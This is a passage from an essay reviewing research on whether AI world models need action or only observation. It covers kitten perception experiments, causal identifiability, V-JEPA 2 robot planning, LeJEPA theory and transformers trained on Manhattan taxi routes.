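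This is close to the view that the loss is the bottleneck. Levine wants large networks and large datasets, and suspects that self-supervised tasks designed by hand will be the next obstacle. He also doesn't require the agent to act throughout its training. In offline reinforcement learning, a network learns from recordings of earlier actions, including those of other agents. He notes that the difficulty is working out what would have happened after actions that nobody took.

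Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in the online magazine The Gradient that AI systems should learn by interacting with their surroundings (*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, 2025). A network trained to predict keeps only what helps with prediction, so if "something easier to learn than a world model" is enough, it will probably learn that instead. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello learned to treat square B4 as empty if B4 didn't come before A4 in the list of moves, a rule that fails in some games. Spiegel doesn't blame capacity, because he regards the problem of building networks that can represent any function as solved. He mainly criticizes language models and systems that join separately trained parts for text, images and action, but his argument also applies to learning from photographs.

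However, an agent can also earn rewards through shortcuts. A robot that only sees wineglasses on a blue tablecloth can learn to reach for the blue. The planner that Alrasheed and colleagues tested closed a door almost as often with an untrained predictor as with a trained one. Levine's argument is much stronger for an agent that has to reach many goals in many places than for acting in general.

### The kitten carousel

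The classic evidence that perception depends on action comes from an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other, which could not walk, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, where one side appears to drop away. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but the ones that had been carried showed no sign of noticing it.

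*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while the apparatus carried it. On the cliff, the kittens succeeded with the first eye and failed with the second, so the passive kittens in the earlier experiment probably didn't fail just because they had become reluctant to move.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had just been less attentive. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to avoid the cliff without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing special to attend to did not. If attention explains the result, the original passive kittens had the right pictures but little reason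 to learn from them. That is closer to a problem with the training task than to a lack of action. But *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) points out that all these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so none was entirely passive.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin also mention another possible interpretation, that the passive kittens saw normally but had not yet learned to connect what they saw with their leg movements. Similarly, a network can give wrong answers about depth even when a probe can recover depth from it. A test of behaviour alone can't distinguish a lack of depth information from a failure to use it.

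A more recent study directly recorded brain activity in pairs of mice that ran on trackballs in front of screens. Only one mouse in each pair controlled what both saw, and visual processing developed normally only in the mice with control. However, the other mice could move differently from their partners, so what they saw did not consistently match their own movements. Either this mismatch or the lack of control itself could therefore explain the result.

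Froese and Ortiz-Garin avoided the problem by joining two people's hands to the same sliding bar. A device in each hand turned the distance to an object into vibrations, and only one person moved the bar. Across 35 pairs, they found no evidence that the active person was better at judging which of two objects was wider. The participants were adults who had already learned to perceive, and several reported strategies that didn't involve perceiving space, so the result is weak evidence about how perception develops.

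### Identical recordings, different pushes

The logical argument for action doesn't depend on the evidence from kittens. Suppose two tables each hold a jug and a wineglass, and each has a hidden motor underneath that runs in half of the recorded clips. At the first table, the motor pulls only the jug, and a hidden rod between the jug and the glass pulls the glass along. At the second, there is no rod, and the motor pulls each object with its own magnet.

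Let M, J and G equal 1 when the motor runs, the jug moves and the glass moves, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Both tables follow the rule J = M. The table with the rod also follows G = J, while the table with the magnets follows G = M. Now someone pushes the jug at a moment unrelated to the motor.

| | Rod | Magnets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clips in which both objects move | 50% | 50% |
| Clips in which neither moves | 50% | 50% |
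| Chance that the glass moves when someone pushes the jug | 100% | 50% |

In the recordings, P(G = 1 | J = 1) is 1 at both tables. But the effect of a push, written P(G = 1 | do(J = 1)), is 1 with the rod and 0.5 with the magnets. A network could predict every clip perfectly and still be unable to distinguish the two tables. Changing the loss would not help, because any loss calculated from these clips alone has the same value for both tables.

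In *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), Xia, Lee and colleagues show how general the problem is. They define a class of neural models that can represent any causal system with a finite number of possible states and no causal loops. For almost every such system, some model in this class matches all the observations exactly but still predicts the effects of interventions wrongly. Capacity is not the bottleneck here, since these models can represent the right answer but the observations can't distinguish it from the wrong ones. Xia and colleagues therefore add an inductive bias, a diagram of which variables may influence which. If we know that the jug and the glass have no hidden cause in common, we can rule out the magnets and get the right answer from the clips.

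The example works only because the clips leave out every useful cue. In a real video, the tablecloth might bulge over the rod, or the jug might move a fraction of a second before the glass. More importantly, the theorem covers recordings in which nobody intervenes, but ordinary videos often show people pushing things.

### Learning from other people's actions

Suppose the collection also includes 100 clips in which someone pushes the jug at random moments. The glass moves in all 100 with the rod but in only about 50 with the magnets, so a network that only watches can now tell the tables apart. But if the person pushes the jug only when the motor is running, the glass moves every time at both tables, and the network again can't distinguish them. A network can therefore learn the effects of actions by watching, provided that people's reasons for acting are unrelated to the hidden causes or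 that the recordings show those reasons.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a network can also learn from recordings how to experiment. Each simulated system had five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen influences between them. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best way to raise a target variable. The network was trained only to imitate the expert's recorded actions. D never influenced E in training, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test, and the network had to discover this by experimenting. The network earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best strategy better than they matched simpler rules based on correlations.

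The network had to act during the test, and in a further experiment observing a new system was not enough. The conditions were also favorable, because the expert was nearly perfect, the supply of examples was unlimited and the network received the values of the variables directly. In a more complex environment with images, Lampinen and colleagues added explanations in words to support learning. The result shows that action during training is not always necessary, but it doesn't show that ordinary videos are good enough.

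### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

V-JEPA 2 comes close to a practical test. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained the model on more than a million hours of video and a million ImageNet photographs, each turned into a clip by repeating the same frame. They write that the model's predictions at this stage do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

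They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. People had operated the arms by remote control, and the recordings included failures as well as successes. For each frame, seven numbers gave the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. From the frames, hand positions and actions up to time k, the predictor estimated the features ẑₖ₊₁ of the next frame. The main loss was

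L = (1/15) Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − E(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

where E is the frozen encoder, xₖ₊₁ is the actual next frame, and the sum covers 15 steps. A second term trained the predictor to work from its own earlier predictions.

To control a robot, the program receives a picture of the goal. It tests many sequences of actions in the predictor, keeps the ones whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture, and then tests similar sequences. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the program plans again from the new camera picture.

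Assran and colleagues ran this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with one ordinary camera and no further training. In three reaching tasks, the hand ended up less than 4 cm from its goal. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) reports success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere else. In these tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate steps, such as the robot holding the object, so the network didn't have to work out the whole plan.

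People who think watching is enough and people who think action is essential are each right about a different part of the system. The encoder, which supplies something like a scene model, learned nothing from the robots, and there were more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. At this stage, it processes each frame separately, as if it were a photograph. The predictor adds the dynamics model, and the network could not plan until it had learned from the robot data. Even the predictor learned only from recorded actions that people had chosen, so the result supports a need for data about actions more than a need for the network itself to act.

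Comparing V-JEPA 2 with the video generator Cosmos suggests that the amount of passive video isn't decisive. Cosmos has seven billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video, but after further training on the same robot data, it generally handled objects worse than V-JEPA 2. Its loss may be part of the reason, but generating video also makes planning much slower, which limits how many actions a program can try out.

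### Photographs or video for robots

If the encoder only has to represent the scene in a single frame, photographs might train it as well as video. In an early comparison, *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (2023), Sudeep Dasari and colleagues trained encoders by pixel reconstruction on different image collections, then used them to teach real robots from demonstrations. ImageNet photographs were competitive with first-person videos of people using their hands, and the kind of images mattered more than the number. However, the encoders learned from single video frames, so the experiment compared the content of the images and did not test the value of motion.

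*A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Xin Wen and colleagues, 2025) also compared training tasks and found that the best one depended partly on the training pictures. DINO and a related method were better than MAE for controlling robots, but their performance dropped when they were trained on pictures that, like the typical scenes robots work in, did not centre on a single object.

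### Random and goal-directed movement

An agent's actions also influence what data it gets. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) shows why this could matter. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar features to two related pictures, such as neighbouring frames of a video. It also keeps the features spread out in a bell curve so they can't all become the same.

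In their idealised world, each hidden variable z follows a bell curve too, and changes from one picture to the next by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value remains. A feature that is a linear function of z has a correlation of ρ between the two pictures. For a purely quadratic feature the correlation is only ρ², and for a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The loss is lowest when the correlation is highest, so the best features are linear in the hidden variables, and Klindt and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers all of them apart from a rotation or reflection. They also prove that, among worlds whose hidden variables change independently with added noise, only those with bell-curve variables guarantee this. The same loss can therefore recover the hidden variables or distort them,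 depending on the data.

They tested this on pictures of a simulated arm, whose hidden variables are the angles of its two joints. One encoder learned from pairs of randomly drawn angles that followed the equation, and another learned from recordings of an arm moving towards goals. A linear function of the joint angles predicted the features with an R² of 0.95 for the random pairs, but never more than 0.50 for the recordings. The gap was smaller for a frozen probe, which predicts the angles from the features. Its R² was 0.95 with random pairs, and 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints with recorded frames eight steps apart.

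The features from random pairs were also better for planning. Following a straight line through them from start to goal produced paths about as short as those planned with the true angles, while the other encoder's paths were longer.

Neither encoder received any actions, and the random angles did not come from a moving arm, so this wasn't a comparison between acting and watching. The recordings also violated several of the theorem's assumptions, so we can't tell which violation mattered most. Klindt and colleagues suggest that agents gathering data for pretraining should explore in something like a random walk. But goal-directed data can still be useful for control. The recordings came from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains a dynamics model on fixed collections of pictures and actions. With only 15 million parameters, the model achieved competitive control on a range of simple tasks, so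 a network does not need to be large to learn usable dynamics on such tasks.

### Finding the way around Manhattan

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a similar advantage for wandering in networks that learned from taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks' only input was text giving a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and they learned to predict the next turn. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained the first of these networks, had concluded that even the best one was far from recovering the true street map, because its routes implied streets that don't exist.

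Beckmann and colleagues looked inside that network and found an accurate map. The network distinguished intersections and represented which streets connect them, but on unusually long trips it sometimes failed to track its position. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position, it completed more trips. So at least in this small world, a network trained only to predict learned more than the collection of easy rules that Spiegel expects.

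The table compares five networks. The intersections column gives the share of intersections that a readout identified at least 90% of the time. The streets column shows how often a probe found the correct next intersection after a turn. In the detour test, a program forced the taxi to make unlikely turns and recorded how often the taxi still reached its destination.

| Training routes | Task | Layers × width | Intersections | Streets | Detours |
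|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | Next turn | 12 × 768 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with noise | Next turn | 48 × 1,600 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random | Next turn | 48 × 1,600 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random | Next turn | 48 × 384 | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random | Next turn and next internal state | 48 × 384 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the data were the most important factor. The second and third networks have the same design and task, but only the one trained on random routes learned a good map. The other processed more text, 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, but this was a smaller collection repeated five times. The number of different routes may therefore explain part of the gap. The kind of route probably matters too, because the shortest taxi routes rarely show where the other turns lead.

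A larger network was not clearly better. The smaller network trained on random routes with the same task had a slightly worse representation of streets but handled detours better. However, the smaller network went through the collection six times and the larger one only once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The last two networks are the best test of the training task, since they share a design, a collection and a training budget. Adding the task of predicting the network's own next internal state raised the probe's streets score from 81.9% to 94.8%, which makes sense because the next state depends on where the street leads. The extra task lowered the score from 39.7% to 17.5% on a second test, which activated one intersection inside the network and checked whether a turn then activated the right neighbour. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more, because the second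 test's score also fell late in training while the probe's score and the network's navigation were still improving.
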